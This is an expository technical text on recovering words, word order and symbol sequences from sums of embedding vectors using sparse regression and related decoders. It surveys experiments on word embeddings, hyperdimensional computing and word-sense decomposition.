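Non-negative basis pursuit recovers a document's words exactly when they form a face of the solid whose corners are the word vectors and the origin, a result that goes back to Donoho and Tanner. Arora and colleagues restate this as the supporting hyperplane property: there is a hyperplane that contains the vectors of all the document's words and has every other word vector, and the origin, strictly on one side. (A hyperplane is the equivalent of a plane in d dimensions. The proof also assumes that the vectors are in general position.)

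In the toy dictionary with "astrophysicist", the hyperplane is the set of points whose inner product with h = (1, 1, −3) is 1. The argument about h in that example shows that such a hyperplane is enough for recovery, because every other answer that gives the same sum has a larger total weight.

We can see why recovery needs a hyperplane by dividing the document's vector by m, the total of its true weights. The result, p, is a weighted average of the document's word vectors. With three words, p lies inside the triangle whose corners are their vectors.

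If the hyperplane doesn't exist, the document's words don't form a face, so p lies inside the solid or on a larger face. Then p can also be written as an average that gives some weight to a word outside the document. Multiplying that average by m gives a different exact answer whose total is no larger than the true answer's, so the decoder can't be relied on to return the true one.

Word counts don't affect the condition, so if the decoder can recover a review that uses "terrible" once, it can also recover the same review with "terrible" twelve times.

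To check the condition, a computer looks for d numbers h and one number b such that

- h · v = b for every word v in the document
- h · v ≤ b − 1 for every other word v
- b ≥ 1, which puts the origin on the same side as the other words

The margin of 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying h and b by the same positive number changes the margin without moving the hyperplane. Finding h and b is a linear program, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the dictionary's size and the dimension.

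Khodak says that such programs are still difficult to solve in practice. He and his co-authors therefore keep only the equations for the document's words as constraints, and minimize the sum of the cubes of the amounts by which h and b violate the inequalities. This problem is smooth and convex, and its minimum is zero exactly when the hyperplane exists.

They ran the check on 500 documents from each collection, and trained vectors were more likely than random ones to pass. They also compared the results with recovery by basis pursuit. When ordinary basis pursuit finds the right words, the non-negative version does too, so the hyperplane must exist. But passing the check does not guarantee that ordinary basis pursuit will succeed, although their paper suggests it does. For example, only the non-negative version recovered the two scientists when "astrophysicist" was in the dictionary.

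### Why a document's words might be easy to separate

Arora and colleagues' explanation is that words that often occur together have vectors close to each other and far from those of other words. A hyperplane can then separate a document's words from the rest of the dictionary more easily than it could separate a random collection of words, whose vectors are scattered among many clusters.

They tried to make this more precise with a simple model of text in which each document has a hidden context vector c, and the probability that word w appears is proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. Under this model, the sum of a document's word vectors is approximately the best estimate of the direction of c. They used SN vectors in their main experiments because training these vectors approximately maximizes the probability of the training text under the same model.

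Arora and colleagues found that some words outside a document have larger inner products with its sum than some words in it, so reading off the sum's nearest neighbours is not enough to decode a review. If the model were a complete description, the document's own words would have the largest inner products. Basis pursuit even recovered words whose inner product with the sum was negative.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Take the invented vectors

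| Word | Vector | Inner product with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| film | (1, 0) | 1.4 |
| cinema | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.64 |
| lawnmower | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 |

and a text that contains "film" twice and "lawnmower" once, so that its sum is (1.4, 0.8). "Cinema" is closer to the sum than "lawnmower" is, even though it isn't in the text. But the line through "film" and "lawnmower" has "cinema" and the origin on the same side, so non-negative basis pursuit recovers the text exactly. In the notation above, h = (1, 2) has an inner product of 1 with both words in the text and −0.4 with "cinema".

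The separating direction h is quite different from the sum, which points mostly towards "film", so closeness to the sum can't explain all the words that basis pursuit recovers. Arora and colleagues left a rigorous explanation to future work.

### Which algorithm to use

OMP sometimes did much worse than basis pursuit in these experiments. Arora and colleagues suspect this is because it relies on the vectors being dissimilar. Documents may be especially hard for it because their words share a topic. OMP first picks the word that best matches the whole sum. This may be a general word for the topic that isn't in the text, as "fruit" was for the list of fruits, and OMP doesn't drop it later.

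Arora and colleagues also tried a non-negative version of OMP, which in each round removes words with negative weights and refits the rest. It recovered documents almost as often as basis pursuit did with SN vectors, but did quite poorly with GloVe vectors, even though the two embeddings have similar training objectives. A greedy method that works well with one embedding may therefore work poorly with another.

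Mousavi and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their survey of compressed sensing. They used 50 documents from two other collections, one of film reviews with a dictionary of 17,000 words and one of subjective and objective sentences with a dictionary of 20,000. They compared GloVe with Rademacher vectors at 50, 100, 200, 300 and 1,600 dimensions. They counted a recovery as successful only if the relative error was below 10⁻⁷, which is a much stricter test than an F1 score, since F1 gives credit for a partly correct list. They concluded that greedy methods are competitive when there are few words to recover, but that minimizing a penalty on the weights works better for longer texts.

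Their comparison included penalties that add up |weight|ᵖ, for some p below 1, instead of |weight|. A smaller p penalizes small weights relatively more, so it favours shorter lists. The theoretical guarantees are better than for basis pursuit, but the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. A smaller p also doesn't fix every mistake. For "astronomer" plus "physicist", p = ½ gives the true answer a penalty of 2, but gives 1.43 "astrophysicist" minus 0.2 "camera" a penalty of only 1.64.

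A decoder can also learn from examples. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) treats recovering words from a text's vector as a privacy attack. An attacker who can't see inside the embedding system collects pairs of texts and their vectors, then trains a model to predict the words from the vectors. One version estimates a separate probability for each word in the vocabulary. Another uses a recurrent neural network to predict one word at a time, taking into account the words it has already predicted.

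This approach also works on embeddings that aren't sums of fixed word vectors. Many newer systems give a word a different vector depending on its context, then pool the vectors in a sentence into one, so there is no fixed dictionary A to solve for. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes attackers who train a neural network to write out the original sentence from the pooled vector. They need sentences to put through the embedding system, but no access to the data that trained it. Unlike sparse regression, a learned decoder provides no equation for checking its answer.

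### Recovering word order from pairs of words

"Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" have the same bag of words but different bags of bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words). The first sentence contains "Alice likes" and "likes Bob", and the second contains "Bob likes" and "likes Alice". If each pair has its own vector, a sum of these vectors can store the pairs in the same way as the sum of word vectors stores the words.

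Certain words tend to come early in a sentence, which gives some clues to the order. *Capturing Word Order in Averaging Based Sentence Embeddings* (Lee, Camacho Collados and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier tests of how much these clues reveal. A classifier given only the average of a sentence's word vectors could tell whether two words were in the right order with 70% accuracy, but its accuracy at detecting sentences with swapped bigrams was 51%, about the same as guessing.

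Arora and colleagues had already built pair vectors by multiplying two word vectors entry by entry. With Rademacher vectors, the entries of the product are ±1/d, so Arora and colleagues multiplied it by √d to bring its length back to 1. The product is the same in either order, so "Alice likes" and "likes Alice" get the same vector. They also found that trained vectors lose their advantage over random ones for recovering pairs.

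Subtracting one word's vector from the next does record the order, but the differences cancel when they are added up. For a four-word sentence,

(w₂ − w₁) + (w₃ − w₂) + (w₄ − w₃) = w₄ − w₁

which leaves only the first and last words. Summers-Stay relied on the same cancellation to link facts into chains of reasoning, but here it destroys the information.

Lee and colleagues prevent the cancellation by applying tanh to each difference before adding. Tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, but it hardly changes small entries, so most of the cancellation remains when the entries are small. Multiplying the differences by 10 first helps, and so does keeping only the sign of each entry. Their best method multiplies each difference by a learned matrix, adds a learned vector, and then applies tanh. They trained it on Wikipedia sentences so that the pairs in a sentence would have a higher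 cosine with the sentence's sum of pairs than other pairs of its words.

They compared the methods using 300-dimensional fastText word embeddings with a vocabulary of two million words. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which every real pair had a higher cosine similarity with the sum than a randomly chosen wrong pair of words from the same sentence.

| Vector for the pair (w, w′) | Sentences |
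|---|---|
| Entry-by-entry product | 5% |
| tanh of w′ − w | 12% |
| tanh of 10 × (w′ − w) | 31% |
| Signs of w′ − w | 42% |
| Learned matrix, then tanh | 46% |

Even the best of these fails on more than half of the sentences. But the test relies on cosines, so it is close to reading off the nearest neighbours, and sparse recovery does far better on the same sums.

The sentence vector that Lee and colleagues decode has three parts: the sum of the words, the sum of the pairs, and the sum of the triples (trigrams). With 300 dimensions each, that makes 900 numbers. The decoder works through them in order:

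1. Use basis pursuit to recover the words from the first part.
2. List every pair that these words could form, and use OMP to find which pairs add up to the second part.
3. List every triple that two overlapping pairs could form, and use OMP to find which triples add up to the third part.
4. Put together every sentence that fits the triples.

Recovering the words first makes it much easier to recover the pairs and triples. A vocabulary of two million words can form four trillion ordered pairs, far too many for a dictionary, but 25 recovered words can form at most 625. These small dictionaries may be why OMP is good enough for the later steps.

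Lee and colleagues tested this on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences of up to 25 words, the average length of a Wikipedia sentence. These are the percentages of sentences for which they recovered everything correctly.

| Method | Words | Pairs | Triples | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pair vectors | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Product pair vectors | 99.8 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Neural autoencoder | – | – | – | 0.0 |

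The product vectors failed the cosine test in 95% of sentences, but OMP recovered all the pairs from them in 97.7%. As with single words, similarity to the sum is a poor guide to what is in it, even when a joint fit easily finds the right answer. The product method's pairs have no order, so Lee and colleagues added markers at the start and end of each sentence to help work out the direction.

The 99.8% for single words is also evidence that trained vectors do better than random ones on real text. For a vocabulary of two million words in 300 dimensions, Donoho and Tanner's curve predicts that basis pursuit will recover the vectors in a sum of about 17 random ones half the time, and many of the sentences must have been longer than 17 words.

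The autoencoder was a long short-term memory network, a neural network trained here to read a sentence word by word, compress it into a vector, and reconstruct it from that vector. It didn't reproduce any test sentence exactly, even when trained on a million sentences. It had only one layer each for reading and writing, so its failure is weak evidence about larger networks. The methods based on sums did about as well with a hundred training sentences as with a million.

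Another way to record order is to give each word a different vector for each position in the sentence. Lee and colleagues point out that for sentences of 25 words, this would make the dictionary 25 times larger. By the same curve for random vectors, enlarging the dictionary from two million entries to 50 million would lower the number of recoverable words from about 17 to about 12.

Pairs alone are enough to reconstruct a sentence if no word occurs more than twice and at most one word occurs twice. When no word repeats, the first word of the sentence is the only one that never comes second in a pair. The pair that starts with it gives the next word, and so on to the end. With more repetition, the pairs can fit several sentences. "Salt and pepper and oil and vinegar" contains the same pairs as "salt and oil and pepper and vinegar". Triples distinguish the two, because only the first contains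 "salt and pepper". If the same pair occurs three or more times, even triples may not be enough, but Lee and colleagues found such sentences to be rare.

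## Decoding sums of random vectors

Giving a symbol a different vector for each position in a sequence is standard practice in hyperdimensional computing, also called vector symbolic architectures, which builds data structures out of long random vectors. Each symbol gets a random vector, for example a thousand coin flips written as +1 and −1, and adding the vectors of a set's members gives a vector for the set. Permutation shuffles a vector's entries in a fixed way, which gives "a in third place" a vector unrelated to that of "a in first place". Binding combines two vectors into one, often by multiplying them entry by entry, and can link "red" to "circle". *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) explains that every symbol in the sum is spread evenly over all the entries, so any subset of the entries represents the same set less precisely.

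A program has to read these sums back, so decoding is part of the design. Random vectors are also a useful baseline for judging word embeddings. They have no synonyms, spelling variants or shared components, so any decoding failure comes from adding too many vectors or from the decoder.

### Ten decoders on the same sums

*Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten decoders. They drew random sequences of symbols from an alphabet of 5, 15 or 100, and gave each symbol a random vector of 500 entries, each +1 or −1. To encode a sequence, they permuted each symbol's vector a number of times that depended on the symbol's position, then added the vectors. The sequences had up to 300 symbols, or 400 for the smallest alphabet. For each length they tried 20 random sets of vectors with 10 sequences each.

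The model is again z = Ax. The dictionary has one vector for each symbol in each position, so a sequence of 95 symbols from an alphabet of 100 is encoded as the sum of 95 of the 9,500 vectors. The decoder has more information than in the word experiments, because k is given, every true weight is 1, and each position holds exactly one symbol.

The ten decoders fall into four groups:

- **Lookup.** Codebook decoding, the field's usual method, takes the inner product of the sum with every symbol's vector for a given position and picks the highest. This is nearest-neighbour reading, one position at a time. A second version, linear regression decoding, first corrects for the expected overlaps between the vectors.
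- **Feedback.** These decoders start from a lookup, subtract the symbols it found and look again. Kleyko and his co-authors tried two kinds of feedback, each with both lookups.
- **LASSO.** Two different solvers fit all the positions jointly. The symbol with the largest weight in each position is the answer.
- **Hybrids.** These repeat LASSO after each subtraction and use feedback to improve its answers. There is one for each LASSO solver.

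### Explaining away

The simpler kind of feedback is called explaining away. Suppose a sum stores the word "cat", and each position has only two candidates. These six vectors are invented:

| Candidate | Vector | Inner product with the sum |
|---|---|---|
| c, first | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| h, first | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1) | 6 |
| a, second | (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 6 |
| o, second | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |
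| t, third | (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1) | 6 |
| p, third | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The vectors for "c", "a" and "t" sum to (3, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1). Lookup returns "hat" because the vectors for "a" and "t" happen to resemble the vector for "h" more than the vector for "c".

Explaining away decodes each position again after subtracting the current guesses for the other positions. For the first position, it subtracts "a" and "t" from the sum, which leaves (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Now "c" scores 6 and "h" scores 2, so the answer becomes "cat".

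Until it is corrected, the wrong guess interferes with decoding the second position. To recheck that position, the decoder subtracts "h" and "t", which leaves "a" plus the difference between "c" and "h". The letter "a" still scores highest, but by 2 to 0 instead of 6 to 0. With many wrong guesses, the subtraction adds more interference than it removes.

Matching pursuit with explaining away, which Kleyko and his co-authors introduced, reduces this risk by fixing one position at a time, starting with the most confident. It measures confidence by the gap between the scores of the best and second-best candidates. In the example, the gap is 4 for the first position and 6 for the other two, so the decoder fixes "a" or "t" first. If it fixes "a", the remainder is (2, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), on which "c" and "h" both score 4, while "t" scores 4 and "p" scores 0. It therefore fixes "t" next, which leaves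 only the first letter's vector in the sum when it chooses between "c" and "h".

### Bits per dimension

Decoding 100 symbols from an alphabet of 5 recovers less information than decoding 100 symbols from an alphabet of 100. To compare such cases, Kleyko and his co-authors convert accuracy into an information rate. If the alphabet has M symbols and the decoder gets a fraction a of them right, each symbol yields

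a log₂(Ma) + (1 − a) log₂(M(1 − a)/(M − 1))

bits. The rate is this number times the length of the sequence, divided by the dimension d. With perfect decoding, the formula gives log₂ M, which is 6.64 bits for an alphabet of 100. At 90% accuracy it gives 5.51 bits, and at the accuracy of random guessing it gives zero.

Identifying an unordered set of k words from a dictionary of N takes log₂(N choose k) bits, and dividing by the dimension d gives the rate. For 36 words out of 100,000, that is 460 bits, or 1.53 bits per dimension in 300 dimensions.

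The same calculation applies to the other methods Summers-Stay and his co-authors compared in 2018. They reported that nearest-neighbour reading recovers two words and LASSO at a single penalty recovers five, which works out to 0.11 and 0.25 bits per dimension. Donoho and Tanner's curve for random vectors predicts that basis pursuit recovers 26 words, or 1.15 bits per dimension.

### Sums without noise

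The hybrids had the highest information rates for every alphabet. The table compares them with the previous records, from 2021. The last column gives the length of the shortest sequence that could carry that much information in 500 dimensions, which is the total number of bits divided by log₂ M.

| Alphabet | Record in 2021 (bits per dimension) | Best hybrid | Symbols needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
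| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 301 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 171 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 | 95 |

The improvement is largest for the alphabet of 100, where the rate more than doubled. The older record for that alphabet is equivalent to 45 perfectly decoded symbols.

LASSO without feedback stayed close to perfect for longer sequences than either lookup method did. The corrected lookup was clearly better than the plain one for the alphabet of 5, but its advantage shrank as the alphabet grew. Explaining away let both lookups handle longer sequences, but their accuracy fell drastically once too many of the first guesses were wrong. Matching pursuit with explaining away handled even longer sequences, and its accuracy declined more gradually.

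The hybrids probably did better than LASSO alone because they subtract exactly one copy of one symbol at every step, which uses the fact that each position holds one symbol with a weight of 1. Basis pursuit can't use that fact. For random dictionaries of this size, Donoho and Tanner's curve implies that basis pursuit should handle about 80 vectors in 500 dimensions, while the best hybrid recovered the equivalent of 95.

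There is still much room for improvement. Each entry in a sum of 95 coin-flip vectors is a whole number between −95 and 95 and carries about 4.3 bits of information, of which the best decoder extracts less than a third.

The 36 words reported in 2018 work out to 1.53 bits per dimension, which would be higher than every rate in the table, but the comparison is rough because the 2018 paper doesn't state a success rate. Kleyko and his co-authors didn't try LASSO over a range of penalties, but they list it as worth exploring and cite the 2018 paper.

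### Sums with added noise

Kleyko and his co-authors added normally distributed noise to the sum in the second experiment. They chose sequence lengths that stored about 0.5 bits per dimension, which were 108, 64 and 38 symbols for the three alphabets. They also added an eleventh decoder, a tree search that decodes one symbol at a time and keeps the two best partial answers at each step.

With too much noise, every decoder did no better than chance. As the noise fell, each one eventually reached its noiseless accuracy. At intermediate noise levels, the ranking depended on the alphabet size. With small alphabets, plain codebook lookup was the first decoder to beat chance as the noise fell, and matching pursuit based on it matched or beat a hybrid. With 100 symbols, the decoders differed little while accuracy was rising. The tree search did better than explaining away and slightly worse than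 the hybrids.

LASSO loses its advantage under heavy noise because it fits the whole vector, including the noise. Lookup avoids this problem because it only compares the candidates' scores.

If the noise in each entry is normal and independent, no method can reliably transmit more than ½ log₂(1 + v) bits per dimension, where v is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At 0.5 bits per dimension, reliable decoding is therefore impossible once the noise has more power than the signal.

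Sums of dictionary vectors can approach this limit. *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size* (2010) studies codes that divide a random dictionary into sections and send the sum of one vector from each section, the same form as Kleyko's sequences. These codes are reliable at rates up to the limit if the decoder finds the combination closest to the received vector. *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025) extends this result to random binomial dictionaries. For a sequence of 38 symbols from an alphabet of 100, an exhaustive search would have to consider 100³⁸ combinations.

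### Clipped sums

The entries of a long sum cover a wide range, so they take many bits to store. In the third experiment, Kleyko and his co-authors limited every entry to the range from −κ to κ. With κ = 3, for example, a 12 became a 3, and the seven possible values fit into three bits. They tried values of κ from 1 to 511, using the sequence lengths at which each decoder had reached its highest rate.

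The entries in a sum of 95 vectors have a typical size of about 10. Limiting entries to the range −3 to 3 changes roughly two thirds of them, while a range of −31 to 31 changes about one in a thousand and needs six bits per entry.

With clipping, explaining away did worse than the lookup it started from, because subtraction only works if the vector is a sum. In the "cat" example, a limit of 1 turns the first entry from 3 into 1. Subtracting "a" and "t" then leaves −1 there, but the vector for "c" has 1. One wrong entry out of six does no harm, but in a long sum with a low limit, most of the entries would be wrong.

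The other decoders came close to their unclipped rates once κ was large enough. A decoder used storage most efficiently at the smallest κ that still gave its full rate. At κ = 1, where the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1, the two lookup methods worked best.

Codebook lookup was not the best decoder overall in any of the three experiments. It did worse than the best decoder by the smallest margin, or did no worse, under heavy noise and severe clipping, where a vector is least like an exact sum.

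### What the extra accuracy costs

Codebook lookup needs 100 inner products of 500-entry vectors, or 50,000 multiplications, to decode one symbol from an alphabet of 100. The best hybrids needed several orders of magnitude more operations per symbol.

The feedback methods repeat the lookup many times. If each position takes one round of correction, explaining away repeats it once per position, or 95 times for 95 symbols. Matching pursuit with explaining away goes through all the remaining positions after fixing each one, which takes up to 95 + 94 + … + 1 = 4,560 lookups. The hybrids also solve a LASSO problem every time they fix a symbol.

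Lookup has another advantage when only one symbol is needed, because it can decode that position alone, while LASSO and the hybrids have to decode the entire sequence. The reported computation figures leave out the one-time calculation that the corrected lookup requires.

More dimensions can replace a better decoder. Kleyko and his co-authors repeated part of the experiment with between 128 and 2,048 dimensions, and every method they tried became nearly perfect when the dimension was high enough. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves how many dimensions are enough for lookup. For a sum of k vectors with weights of 1, drawn from a random dictionary of N, a threshold of ½ on the inner products picks out the right vectors with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

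d ≥ 8k ln(2N/δ)

For 20 vectors from a dictionary of 538,116, Vompa's bound gives about 2,300 dimensions for lookup to succeed half the time. Basis pursuit needs about 300. The bound is conservative, so lookup could work with fewer than 2,300, but both requirements grow in proportion to k. On random vectors, basis pursuit therefore reduces the required dimension by a roughly constant factor. This comparison is for a typical sum, and Vompa cites a proof that lookup needs a dimension that grows roughly with k² if it has to work for *every* set of k vectors.

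### Newer comparisons

Research since 2023 has mostly changed the vectors or the type of sum, and the general ranking of the decoders has held up. Angioli, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations*, repeated the capacity test in 500 dimensions with the same three alphabets, but used only codebook lookup. They replaced the coin-flip entries with points on a circle, such as 16 equally spaced angles. Lookup was more accurate on these vectors than on ordinary integer sums, even though the integers took 32 bits per entry and the angles only 4. Full-precision angles, at 128 bits per entry, were only slightly more accurate.

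Sums of bound pairs are harder to decode. In *Decoding Superpositions of Bound Symbols Represented by Distributed Representations*, Hersche, Opala and colleagues took two lists of 110 random vectors in 256 dimensions, multiplied a vector from one list by a vector from the other, and added up several such products. Their decoder finds the two factors of a product without checking all 12,100 possible pairs. With one round of explaining away per pair, it could recover only one pair with more than 99% accuracy. Two rounds per pair raised this to five, and four didn't help further. Making four guesses in parallel in each round and subtracting the most promising one raised it to eight. By the formula for sets, eight pairs carry 0.36 bits per dimension.

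One result from 2026 changes the ranking, but for a different kind of sum. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary and a decoder together, on the internal activations of two models. He compared a greedy decoder, based on matching pursuit, with one that corrects all the weights jointly in each round. To test them, he replaced the activations with each decoder's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the error rose by 0.04 with the greedy decoder and by 0.13 with the joint one, for the same amount of computation. On the image model CLIP, the two were nearly tied, at 0.020 and 0.026.

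Vompa's explanation is that the language model's activations have a few very large weights and many small ones, so a greedy decoder can remove the large ones before they distort the rest. In Kleyko's sums all the weights are equal, which suits greedy methods least. Nobody knows the true components of an activation, so Vompa's experiment measures how well the decoders reconstruct the vector, not whether they find the right components.

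### Choosing vectors that are easy to decode

Someone who designs the vectors can also make decoding easier by not choosing them at random. Deng and Raviv (2025), in *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery*, start from the columns of a Hadamard matrix, which are perpendicular vectors of +1s and −1s. In four dimensions, they are

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1)

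Adding the first vector twice and the last once gives (3, 1, 1, 3). Its inner products with the four vectors are 8, 0, 0 and 4, and dividing by four gives the exact counts, 2, 0, 0 and 1. With a little noise, rounding to the nearest whole number still gives the right counts.

A space of d dimensions can hold at most d perpendicular vectors. To represent more symbols than that, Deng and Raviv build each symbol's vector from several blocks, each filled with one of a small set of perpendicular columns. A Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code, determines which column goes into each block. For example, 16 blocks of 16 entries can give 65,536 vectors in 256 dimensions, with no two having a cosine above 0.19. To decode a sum, rounding gives the number of times each column was used in each block, and a second algorithm finds the symbols that would produce those counts. Within certain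 limits on the number of vectors and the noise, this algorithm is guaranteed to find the right symbols, even if a few of the counts are wrong.

*Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2024) applies a related idea to the same task Hersche et al. used, with 256 dimensions and lists of 110 symbols. It recovers about five pairs, while parallel guessing recovers eight.

Word embeddings can't be designed this way, because keeping all the vectors far apart would lose the similarities that make them useful.

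## Decomposing vectors that nobody made by adding words

Sparse regression can be run on any vector of the right length, whether or not somebody made it by adding dictionary vectors. The vector for "tornado" came from training, but LASSO still writes it as mostly "hurricane", with some "typhoon" and "tractor" and a small negative amount of "opium". There is no known correct list of words to check this one against, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

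### Two words merged into one

Some vectors have a half-known recipe. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied words with several meanings. "Tie" can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical action, but it has only one vector. They proposed that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the meanings would have had if each had been a separate word. Nobody has those vectors for real words, so they made ambiguous words of their own:

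1. Train word vectors on Wikipedia in the usual way.
2. Pick pairs of words at random, and replace every occurrence of either word with a new word that stands for both.
3. Train vectors for the new words on the altered text, keeping the vectors of all unaffected words fixed.
4. Compare each new vector with a weighted sum of the two original vectors.

Their theory predicts both the words in the sum and their weights. If one word of a pair makes up 70% of the merged word's occurrences, its weight should be 0.7 and the other word's weight 0.3.

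The prediction comes from a model of text in which a word's vector is approximately a linear transformation of its average context, with the same transformation for every word. (The context of an occurrence is itself a weighted average of the nearby words' vectors.) A merged word has the contexts of both original words, so its average context is a weighted average of theirs. Linear transformations preserve weighted averages, so the merged word's vector is approximately a weighted average of the original words' vectors, with the same weights. Arora and his co-authors tested the transformation by fitting it on two thirds of the words and predicting the GloVe vectors of the rest. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was about 0.95, against 0.58 without the transformation.

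For the merged words, the error is the squared distance between the trained vector and the predicted one, divided by the squared length of the prediction.

| Pairs merged | GloVe: cosine | GloVe: error | SN: cosine | SN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The last row is an extreme case, in which merged words replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

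Two unrelated 300-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so a cosine of 0.91 is very unlikely to be an accident. But the trained vector is still far from an exact sum. Even the best rescaling of the prediction leaves an error 41% as long as the trained vector, compared with about 5% from rounding a sum of 36 words to two decimal places. The argument that a short exact answer is the only one assumes a true sparse sum, so it doesn't apply here.

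The cosine also depends little on the rarer word of each pair. Suppose one word is ten times as common as the other. The predicted vector is then 0.91 times the common word's vector plus 0.09 times the rare word's. If the two vectors are perpendicular, a merged word that simply kept the common word's vector would still have a cosine of 0.995 with the prediction. Words picked at random often differ this much in frequency, so the average cosines could be high even if the rare words contributed little to the merged vectors.

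A second test used real ambiguous words. WordNet, a hand-made database of word meanings, gives a definition and example sentences for each sense of a word. Arora and colleagues turned each of these short texts into a vector, then measured the cosine between a word's own vector and the nearest weighted combination of its sense vectors. The average was between 0.72 and 0.76 for three kinds of embedding, compared with about 0.1 expected for a random vector and three sense vectors. The senses therefore account for a lot of the word's vector, but they leave out a part about two thirds as long as the vector itself. Some of that must be due to the crude way of building sense vectors from a paragraph of text.

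### Discourse atoms

Knowing that the vector for "tie" is roughly a sum of vectors for its senses isn't enough to recover those senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum. To narrow down the choice, Arora and colleagues required words to share the vectors they are built from. The clothing sense of "tie" should use the same vector as "shoe" and "jacket".

Arora and his co-authors looked for a dictionary of m vectors such that every word in the vocabulary is close to a weighted sum of at most k of them. This is sparse coding. Unlike the regressions so far, it has to find the dictionary as well as the weights. A standard algorithm, k-SVD, alternates between finding the best few weights for each word with the dictionary held fixed and adjusting the dictionary vectors to reduce the remaining error. They called the resulting vectors discourse atoms, because each seems to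 correspond to a subject of conversation.

They settled on k = 5 and about 2,000 atoms, using 300-dimensional SN vectors. An atom has no name, so they described each by the words nearest to it:

| Atom | Nearest words for "tie" | Nearest words for "spring" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| 2 | season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
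| 4 | wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

Most of these are recognizable meanings, and the algorithm found them without being told that either word was ambiguous. But opera has no obvious connection to "tie". Arora and his co-authors say that the last atom or two is often a mistake. The algorithm returns five atoms however many senses a word has, and only a reader who knows English can spot the spurious ones.

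Allowing more atoms makes this worse. The atoms chosen for a word tend to be quite different, so their squared weights add up to at most roughly the squared length of the word's vector. For a vector of length 1, five equal weights can be at most about 0.45 each, and twenty at most about 0.22. A weight of 0.22 is about the size of the largest accidental match between a random vector and 2,000 random atoms in 300 dimensions. Arora and his co-authors found that raising k often brought in atoms that matched no sense of the word.

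Some evidence suggests that the atoms aren't arbitrary. When the algorithm was run again from different random starting points, a large share of the atoms in one dictionary had a very close counterpart in the other. Nearly all the weights were positive, although nothing required it. But around 100 of the 2,000 atoms seemed to mean nothing and were removed.

They also tested the atoms on a task they called a police lineup. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses between them, and described each sense by eight related words. The program was given one of the words and 20 senses, some belonging to other words, and had to pick out the right ones. When it chose four, its precision was 65% and its recall 75%, similar to that of graduate students who weren't native speakers. This result doesn't come from the atoms alone. There are far fewer atoms than word senses, so the scoring also used the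 similarity between the word's own vector and each sense.

### "Reefs" as a sum of other words

Discourse atoms need a human reader to name them. Templeton (2021), in *Word Equations*, avoided this by building the dictionary out of words, so every element has a label. He started with the 30,000 most frequent words of a 300-dimensional fastText embedding, kept only lower-case nouns, verbs and adjectives, and selected 3,000 of those to cover the space well. He added 11 vectors for grammar, such as the average of all nouns or the average difference between singular and plural.

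His program first measures how much of each grammar vector a word contains and subtracts those parts. It then runs LASSO on the remainder. This is the full equation for "reefs", one of 25 words that he picked at random:

| Ingredients | Weights |
|---|---|
| Words with positive weights | islands 0.68, rocks 0.25, dredging 0.19, oysters 0.18, tropical 0.086, underwater 0.075, dunes 0.068, seas 0.063, diver 0.06, sandstone 0.042, marine 0.02 |
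| Words with negative weights | demon −0.025, french −0.012, witches −0.0041 |
| Grammar, positive | direction shared by common words 0.40, plural 0.35, verb 0.28, adjective 0.12, number 0.096, adverb 0.096, proper noun 0.089 |
| Grammar, negative | capitalization −0.66, past tense −0.058, participle −0.019, noun −0.014 |

The large terms in the equation for "reefs" are islands, rocks, oysters and the plural, which together define the word fairly well. The small terms include a demon and witches, which seem unrelated. The verb vector also has a sizable positive coefficient and the noun vector a slightly negative one, although "reefs" is usually a noun. This is probably because Templeton made the grammar vectors perpendicular to each other by subtracting from each one whatever it shared with those before it. The vector labeled "noun" is therefore no longer the average noun.

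The other equations also contain odd terms, and not all of their weights are tiny. "Churchill" contains −0.14 "astronomer", and "autistic" contains −0.25 "papal". A negative term may cancel something unwanted that a larger term brought in, as "camera" did for "astrophysicist" in the toy example, or it may be an accident. Templeton's penalty corresponds to λ = 0.175 in the form of LASSO used earlier, where the error term is halved. If the 3,000 words and the target were all random vectors of length 1, about seven of the words would have a dot product with the target above 0.175 in absolute value by chance. So a random vector would also get an equation, although a shorter one.

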